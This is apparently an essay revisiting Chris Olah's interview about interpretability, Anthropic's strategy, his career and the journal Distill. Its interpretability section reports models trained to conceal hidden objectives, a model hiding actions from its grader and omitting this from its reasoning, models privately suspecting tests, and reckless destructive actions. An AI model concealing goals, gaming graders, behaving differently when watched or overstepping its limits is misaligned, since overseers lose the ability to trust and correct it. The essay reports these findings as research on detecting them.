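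Wiblin also brings up neuroscience, where a far larger community has worked for decades without explaining the brain. Olah takes this seriously but thinks artificial networks are easier to study. A neuroscientist can record only a few neurons for a limited time, while anyone with a copy of a network can record every neuron and read every weight. Vision networks also reuse each neuron across the whole image, which may leave 10,000 times fewer distinct neurons to study than in a comparable biological network.

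### What looking inside has caught

Hubinger's post describes an "auditing game" that Olah's team at OpenAI used to check its progress. One researcher secretly alters a network, for example, so that it labels any picture of both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher then has to identify the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes.

In 2025 Anthropic played a version of this game with a language model. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues including Hubinger, describes the experiment. The researchers trained a model to do whatever it had learned that graders favour, even where the graders were known to be wrong, and to conceal this when asked. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training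 data and prompting. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. This is evidence for the mulligan, but the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so their success can't be credited to interpretability alone.

By 2026 such methods were part of Anthropic's pre-release checks on its models. The results appear in system cards, the long reports that developers publish on a new model's abilities and safety. In April, Anthropic published one for Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. According to *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, the company's tools had found that features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active while the model was breaking rules. In one training episode, the model worked out how to hide its actions from the grader and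 did not mention this in its written reasoning. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier versions of the model.

The tools also found signs that the model privately suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the card, breaks this down by turns of conversation. The suspicion appeared only internally in 6.5% of turns, only in the model's words in 0.8%, and in both in 0.3%. Someone reading the output would therefore have seen no sign of suspicion in about six in seven of the turns that clearly had one. A model may behave better when it suspects a test, so this affects how far to trust the rest of the results.

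In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive. This comes close to what Olah hoped for, which was to see what a model is doing at the time. Højmark and colleagues cite a stronger result for Claude Fable 5, the same model with stricter safeguards. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, which shows that the representation was affecting what the model did.

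By the end of 2026, interpretability was catching some problems some of the time and beginning to explain a few parts of how models work. But when Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" that September, it did so because of how models had behaved in incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with "low" for the next model.

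Critics doubt that the method Olah described will go much further. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Laura Hiscott and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argue that models are complex systems, like weather or brains, and that nobody should expect to compress one into an explanation a person can hold in mind. They also argue that a decade of work has produced little of practical use, and they recommend studying broad patterns of activity instead of individual neurons and circuits. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, reached a similar position from within the field. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he and his colleagues gave up complete reverse engineering as their aim and chose to work on specific safety problems, using the simplest method that helps.

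Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the ambitious aim the same year in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He compared the goal to a brain scan for AI and pointed to the auditing game as early progress. He wanted interpretability to detect most problems reliably by 2027, but feared that very powerful AI might arrive first.

The 2026 system cards weaken the complaint that nothing practical has come of this research. But much of what worked was closer to what Hendrycks and Nanda recommend than to tracing circuits neuron by neuron, so the cards don't vindicate that approach. A typical tool is a probe, a simple formula that uses a model's internal numbers to predict one chosen property, such as whether the model is aware of a grader. Probes are useful and take little compute, but they share the limit that Olah saw in earlier work on language models, where researchers found only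 what they had thought to look for.

### Training the models one worries about

Most of these findings required inside access to the newest models, and Olah gives that need as the main reason Anthropic exists. He told Wiblin that large models were probably the greatest source of AI risk in the foreseeable future, and that he had "a lot of sympathy" for people who feared Anthropic would speed up their development.

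Olah's main argument starts from the claim that large models are coming anyway, unless something dramatic happens. His colleague Danny Hernandez had found that the computing power used to train the largest models doubled about every three and a half months, or roughly elevenfold a year. Olah then argues that large models differ in kind from small ones. For example, a model too small to be coherent can't be used to study why models give false answers to questions they can answer. Safety researchers who rely on other people's models work on old ones, because they lack the equipment, money and know-how. Olah estimates the delay at six months to a year for a safety team inside a company that trains large models but keeps safety research separate from training, and at up to three years for a university laboratory. Anthropic would remove the delay by doing safety research and training together.

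The first two claims have held up well. The delay is also real. The o3 study came out more than a year after o3 did, even though Apollo had OpenAI's cooperation. But outsiders can keep up if a developer gives them access, though they then depend on the developer's goodwill. METR, for example, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release.

Olah also sketches some numbers, which he offers only as suppositions. Suppose another laboratory spends 5% of its effort on safety and Anthropic spends 50%, and suppose that access to large models makes safety research 20 times as effective. He doesn't multiply them, but the result would be

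(0.50 × 20) ÷ (0.05 × 1) = 200,

or 200 times as much safety work for the same total effort. The trouble is that the two suppositions fit different rivals. A company that trains large models and spends 5% on safety has much of the access that is supposed to be worth a factor of 20, and if it has all of it, the ratio falls to 10. A university group may lack the access, but it may also spend far more than 5% on safety. The sum leaves out the size of each organisation as well, and it leaves out harm. Even a correct 200 would say nothing about how much Anthropic speeds up everyone else. Olah knows this, and says one must also multiply by how carefully a company behaves in the race, for which he gives no figure.

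Olah also thinks that failing to get AI's benefits could be as bad as the dangers, because systems that did what people wanted could help with factory farming, poverty, disease and climate change. Wiblin prefers to weigh AI's risks against other risks it might lower, such as nuclear war. Olah wants present suffering to count as well, and says he sometimes wishes he could work on it directly. But this argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that large models are inevitable. If others will build them anyway, most of the benefits will come without Anthropic, which contributes only by making the models safer or making them arrive sooner.

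The racing objection is harder to answer. Olah doesn't regard more capable AI as harmful in itself, but he worries about races that tempt companies to cut corners. He admits that each organisation that uses more computing power reinforces the trend. He says it matters a lot whether a company's models are slightly smaller than the largest ones being trained or larger than them. He also says a flashy demonstration may attract more investment than a dry technical result.

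By that standard, Anthropic ended up on the riskier side. Size and ability aren't the same thing, but competitors respond to ability. In June 2026, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced Fable 5 as state-of-the-art on nearly all the benchmarks Anthropic had tried. The review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* called its successor the most capable public model at release "by a healthy margin". In November, Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. The previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had scored 169. Epoch had measured the frontier as rising about 14 points a year, so the lead was worth roughly four months, but GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched Fable 5.2 within days. Anthropic's publicity was also attention-grabbing. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with two solved problems in the physics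 of black holes and a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

This doesn't prove that Anthropic sped up the race, since OpenAI was clearly able to reach the same level. But with the company at the front of the race, it is harder to hope that its effect would be marginal. Mowshowitz also cites METR's estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3.

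Olah's remaining argument is addressed to people who think large models are too dangerous to build. He says they should want a drastic slowdown, perhaps a moratorium above a certain size, but he doesn't expect one without compelling evidence, which he thinks can come only from research on large models. Five years later there was more evidence, and Amodei was using Anthropic's position to argue for limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he called for mandatory risk assessments, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training, but opposed a general pause. He also delayed the pretraining of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

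## A research career without a degree, and the work of explaining research

Olah had no university degree when he helped start Anthropic. In episode 108, Wiblin asks how he managed without one and whether anybody should copy him.

In high school in Toronto, Olah joined HackLab, a community technology workshop. Shortly before the city's G20 summit, police arrested another member, Byron Sonne, who had been recording the locations of temporary security cameras. They found a hobby chemistry and electronics lab in his house and decided that he was making bombs. Olah knew Sonne only slightly, but other people were distancing themselves, and he felt strongly that someone should stand by him. He went to bail hearings during his first year at university, then took a year off to attend the trial.

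Wiblin's introduction dates Olah's departure to 2009, which is too early. Police arrested Sonne in June 2010 (York University, *Tweeting the Evidence in R v Sonne*, 2012), and a judge acquitted him of all charges on 15 May 2012 (Maclean's, *Guilty of curiosity*, 2012), so the year off was about 2011–12. Olah doubts that he helped much. He attended court and typed up what he heard, and his *Byron Sonne Trial Notes* are still online under the username colah. He thinks his most useful contribution was a transcript of a police interrogation that let the lawyers click on a line and jump to that moment in the video.

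The case left him with months of free time, which he spent on 3D printing. This work won him a Thiel Fellowship in 2012, a grant from the investor Peter Thiel's foundation for people under 20 to pursue their own projects. The Thiel Foundation's *Peter Thiel Announces 2012 Class of “20 Under 20” Thiel Fellows* (2012) lists Olah, aged 19, as one of twenty people who would each get $100,000 over two years. Olah thinks the endorsement was worth more than the money. The adults in his life had not supported his plans until a third party did.

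The printing project didn't last. At a dinner with Dario Amodei, then a graduate student, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, Olah explained how free design software for 3D printers might help end scarcity. Karnofsky replied that the project didn't seem valuable but was a great way to develop skills. Olah took a few years to forgive this and now thinks Karnofsky was right. A printer that can print 80% of itself is further from copying itself than it sounds, because the missing parts are the hard ones.

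About a year into the fellowship, Olah switched to machine learning. Michael Nielsen, who was writing a textbook on neural networks, ran a seminar in Toronto to try out the material, and for six months or a year Nielsen treated him much like one of his graduate students. After Olah gave a talk at Google, the engineer Jeff Dean took him on at Google Brain, where his internship lasted two years. There a colleague, Alexander Mordvintsev, found that an early form of feature visualization, aimed at a whole layer of neurons, produced hallucinatory pictures, and Olah dropped all his other projects to join in. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018) dates these pictures to 2015 and says that the code, released as DeepDream, "grew into a small art movement". Olah regrets that the attention came before the understanding. He compares DeepDream to the distorted piece of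 glass that somebody must have looked through before there were microscopes, and the refined technique to the microscope. He later moved to OpenAI to build a team around such work.

### Who should skip university

People ask Olah whether to go to university more often than they ask him anything else. He thinks almost all of them should, because most people work better when something outside them sets the pace. He makes an exception for people who have already completed a large project of their own without being made to, and who can afford to support themselves. Wiblin suspects that talent matters more. Olah guesses that self-motivation matters most, but says he isn't qualified to advise people very different from himself.

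His evidence is the Thiel fellows he saw thrive. Many had done significant projects beforehand, and the 2012 announcement supports this. One fellow had written a study app with over 1.5 million downloads, and another had run a web-hosting business at 13. But the foundation presumably chose them partly for such projects, so their success is weak evidence of how well the test would work on ordinary applicants. Olah also mentions that some of the fellows who did well had finished a degree before they were 20.

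He names two drawbacks that he underestimated, one of them social. University makes it much easier for young people to find friends and partners, and at Google even the other interns were doctoral students several years older than him. When he later tried to befriend doctoral students, some addressed him as "Dr. Olah" and asked to be his intern.

Not having a degree also makes it harder to immigrate. Olah says that almost all US visas require an undergraduate degree, which is a little too strong. Temple University's *Specialty Occupation* explains that the H-1B, the usual visa for skilled workers, requires a bachelor's degree in the specialty "or its equivalent". According to LexisNexis (2015), three years of increasingly responsible work customarily count as one year of college. Twelve years of work can therefore replace a degree, but somebody who starts at 19 will be 31 by then, so for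 young researchers Olah is right in practice. His own visa was for an "alien of extraordinary ability", evidently the O-1. Stony Brook University's *O-1 Status* says applicants must show sustained national or international recognition. A foreigner without a degree therefore needs a reputation before moving to the US, even though many AI researchers build their reputations there.

Olah is more relaxed about doctorates. He tells people to compare specific research groups, in both universities and companies, and ask where they would learn most. He says people in machine learning care mainly about results, and that one university even encouraged him to apply for a professorship. He wouldn't extend this to law or medicine.

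### Advice from one career

Olah first became known for illustrating difficult ideas in machine learning. For a while he may have been the best in the world at combining drawing with knowledge of the subject, though he wasn't exceptional at either. He explains this with the Pareto frontier, an idea from economics. Each person has one score for machine learning and another for drawing, and is on the frontier if nobody else is at least as good at both and better at one. Universities train huge numbers of people to excel at a single standard skill, so few people are in the middle of the frontier. In a field of 10,000 researchers, 100 are in the top 1% at machine learning. If drawing ability is unrelated, only about one of them would also be in the top 1% at drawing.

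The same calculation applies to any two skills, including machine learning and juggling. Fifty skills make 1,225 possible pairs, and most are useless, so Olah adds that choosing one takes some taste. He distinguishes his drawings from interdisciplinary work because they met a need that machine learning researchers already had. Wiblin points out that with interdisciplinary work, neither discipline may want the result. Olah thinks highly of combining technical skill with managing people, and science with web development, which lets researchers explore their data interactively.

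80,000 Hours reused this advice in its 2025 compilation of career tips from guests, *Serendipity, weird bets, & cold emails that actually work*. Karnofsky, who also appears in it, recommends becoming outstanding at something, because people who are incredible at a skill are far more in demand than people who are great at it. Olah's approach of being fairly good at two things is also a way of becoming outstanding, even though it sounds like the opposite, because it involves choosing something that hardly anyone else is attempting.

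Olah separates research taste, the ability to pick good problems and good ways to attack them, from technique, the ability to carry out the work. Taste develops slowly because researchers normally have to finish a project to learn whether it was worth starting. To speed this up, he suggests that students list problems that might be important and have a mentor rate each from one to ten. A student who disagrees with a rating can discuss it with the mentor or run the experiment. For technique, he recommends pair programming, in which two people work on the same code together, because much of a programmer's skill is in small habits that colleagues rarely see.

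Olah also compares research to a market in which people invest in ideas. One strategy is to work on what everybody agrees is important, which is a real contribution if it brings an important result a month sooner. The other is to beat the market by finding something it undervalues, either because one cares about things other people don't or because one has noticed something they haven't. Interpretability was Olah's bet, and he said in 2021 that the jury was "still a little out" on its value. Wiblin warns that the people who passed on a neglected idea may have been right. This advice is also in some tension with the mentor's ratings, since a mentor's judgement will often reflect the consensus, and a student who works only on ideas rated ten is unlikely to beat it.

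Olah got several opportunities through cold emails. He spent about a week on one to Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning researcher who was looking for doctoral students, and Bengio accepted him, though he didn't go. Olah finds 99% of the cold emails he receives terrible. Some ask him to do the sender's homework, and he probably won't answer even a polite request for a half-hour call about getting into machine learning. The emails that worked for him were under a page, but he had read five of the recipient's papers before writing. He suggests writing to somebody slightly less famous whose work one really cares about. This approach relies on the recipient being able to see the effort. A thoughtful question about five papers was good evidence in 2021 that the sender had read them, but it is weaker evidence now that a language model can write one in a minute.

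All of this advice comes from someone for whom it worked, as Olah himself says. He repeatedly calls himself lucky and admits that the field was easier to enter when it was small. Google Brain had about 30 people when he arrived. The Thiel Fellowship had drawn nearly a thousand applicants by 2012, and the other applicants might have equally sensible advice that nobody has asked for. Karnofsky likewise acknowledges in the 2025 compilation that his views come mostly from looking at people who are doing great things and asking how they got there. That method can't distinguish habits that cause success from habits that are just as common among people who fail.

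Survivorship bias affects some of Olah's advice more than the rest. His advice about emails draws on both the good and the bad ones he has received. His advice to beat the market is much more exposed to the bias, because a successful bet makes a career, while people whose bets fail are seldom interviewed.

Near the end of the episode he offers a way to keep going when the odds are long. A micromarriage, which he invented partly as a joke, is a one-in-a-million chance of meeting the person one will marry. A party with a one-in-a-thousand chance is worth 1,000 of them, even if nothing comes of it. If each party has a chance p, the chance that at least one of n parties works out is

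1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

which for a hundred such parties is about 9.5%. Olah agrees that the same unit could apply to finding an outstanding job. The numbers are soft. Wiblin guesses that p is somewhere between one in a thousand and one in a hundred, and at the higher figure a hundred parties give 63%. But Olah mostly uses the unit to get himself out of the house, and it doesn't need to be accurate for that.

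### What bad explanations cost

So much of machine learning was badly explained that there was an opening for someone who could draw it. Olah thinks most fields are badly explained, and he calls the problem research debt. The name adapts "technical debt", programmers' term for the extra work that hastily written code creates later. Olah and Carter's *Research Debt* (2017) defines it as "the accumulation of missing interpretive labor", where interpretive labour is the energy people put into explaining or understanding an idea. The debt includes poor explanations, clumsy notation, bad definitions and ideas that nobody has worked into their final form.

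Olah compares reaching the frontier of a subject to climbing a mountain that each generation makes taller by piling on more rock. Many researchers are proud of the climb, but he thinks much of it is unnecessary and that the problem gets worse as a field ages. He takes an extreme case from the mathematician William Thurston, who, in Olah's paraphrase, described how someone can kill a field by solving its easy problems and not explaining the solutions. Newcomers can't build on results they can't follow, and they get no credit for redoing the work.

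Good explanations are valuable because one person writes them and many people read them. Olah's most popular tutorial, on a type of neural network called an LSTM, has been read several million times. Saving a million readers one second each adds up to about 278 hours.

Among researchers who all want to understand each other, the effect depends on the size of the group. Suppose that n people each spend a hours explaining their own work and b hours understanding each colleague's. The total is

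T = an + bn(n − 1).

The first term grows in proportion to n, and the second grows roughly with n². Suppose a is 50 hours, b is 1 hour, and doubling the time spent explaining halves the time spent understanding. Each person then spends 50 more hours writing and saves half an hour on each of n − 1 colleagues, so the change breaks even at 101 people. It raises the total from 4,950 hours to 6,225 in a group of 50, but cuts it from 49,800 hours to 39,900 in a group of 200.

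Olah also uses the model to explain why fields split. If nobody can spend more than 300 hours on all this, the original group can grow to 251 people before someone has to stop following a colleague's work. With the better explanations, it can grow to 401.

Real researchers don't read everyone in their field, which weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. The benefit then depends on how many people read each explanation. In this example, the extra 50 hours save time overall only if there are more than 100 readers, and many papers never get that many. The bigger difficulty is that the time saved goes to other people. If one researcher in the group of 200 explains better while nobody else does, that researcher loses 50 hours and the 199 colleagues save 99.5 hours between them.

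Olah has noticed that experts can work hard on an explanation, hear that it is difficult to follow, and then make it worse. He suspects this happens partly because they have already memorised the terms, so reading their own text takes up none of their working memory, the handful of items a person can keep in mind at once. When they respond to complaints by adding detail, they give the reader even more to keep in mind. He also suspects that they know why the subject is worth the trouble and forget that the reader doesn't yet. He hasn't tested this hypothesis, but it leads him to recommend diagrams, labels on equations, reminders in the margin, fewer new terms, and an order that doesn't make the reader connect distant passages, though he doesn't recommend leaving out the hard part.

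### Distill

In 2017 Olah and Carter thought that plenty of researchers wanted to do this work, which they called distillation, but that it lacked a career path because nobody saw it as a real contribution. Their remedy was Distill, a new online machine learning journal that they edited, which published interactive articles and unusually clear explanations. Google, OpenAI, DeepMind and Y Combinator Research backed the journal, according to Wikipedia's *Distill (journal)*. Wiblin and Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025) both date it to 2018, but the essay *Research Debt* appeared there on 22 March 2017.

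Olah describes Distill, a peer-reviewed journal, as an adaptor between blog-style work and academic credit. A brilliant blog post did little for an academic's career, but the same work in a journal might count towards a job or promotion. If it did, more people would produce such work.

After a little over a year, the editors of Distill (2018) reported more than a million readers and an average of 23 citations per paper, though they warned that comparing this average with those of larger journals was unfair because Distill had published only 12 papers. They also reported that few researchers had the design skills the articles needed, so the editors, all volunteers, were giving authors as much as 20 to 80 hours of help per article. Distill needed authors with the same rare combination of skills that had made Olah valuable.

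By the time of the interview, Olah no longer thought that lack of reward was the main obstacle to producing Distill-style articles. They are very hard to make, and the people who make them do so out of passion. Earning the same credit as an ordinary paper won't persuade many people to write a tutorial that takes five times the effort. He had also misjudged the institutions. Flexible ones would reward good work wherever it appeared, traditional ones found Distill too strange to count, and few were in between, where a journal's approval could change the outcome.

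Some critics accused Distill of corruption because its editors published in their own journal. ML Anthology's *Distill 2017* lists five papers from the first year, and Olah or Carter wrote or co-wrote three of them, including *Research Debt*. The editors did often publish in Distill, then, at least at first, but that doesn't show that they went easy on each other. They brought in independent editors for such cases, and say they turned down several of their own articles to avoid the appearance of favouritism. Olah says the overlap arose because few people do this work, and most of them either ran Distill or knew someone who did.

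Wiblin asks whether Distill will close, and Olah doesn't say. On 2 July 2021, almost six weeks before the episode came out, the editors of Distill (2021) announced a one-year hiatus that might become permanent. Olah helped to draft the notice, which gives the same two reasons for doubting the original theory and adds burnout. Editors spent many hours mentoring someone on an article and then had to decide whether to accept it. They also worried that running Distill half-heartedly would discourage others from starting something better. The hiatus is now indefinite, according to Distill's website.

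Olah remained proud of the articles and of some experiments in reviewing. For one controversial paper, Distill invited researchers to publish responses instead of writing private reviews, and some worked on theirs for months. The editors concluded that reviewers try much harder when the paper matters and others will see their work. Olah was less impressed with ordinary peer review, and cited a test at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in which a second set of reviewers accepted only about half of the papers the first set had accepted.

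The notice predicts that most such articles will end up on their authors' own websites. Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish this way in their Transformer Circuits Thread. Self-publishing avoids the dispute over editors publishing their own work in their journal, and an employer can pay for the kind of work that volunteers did at Distill. No outside editor has to approve the work before it appears, either.
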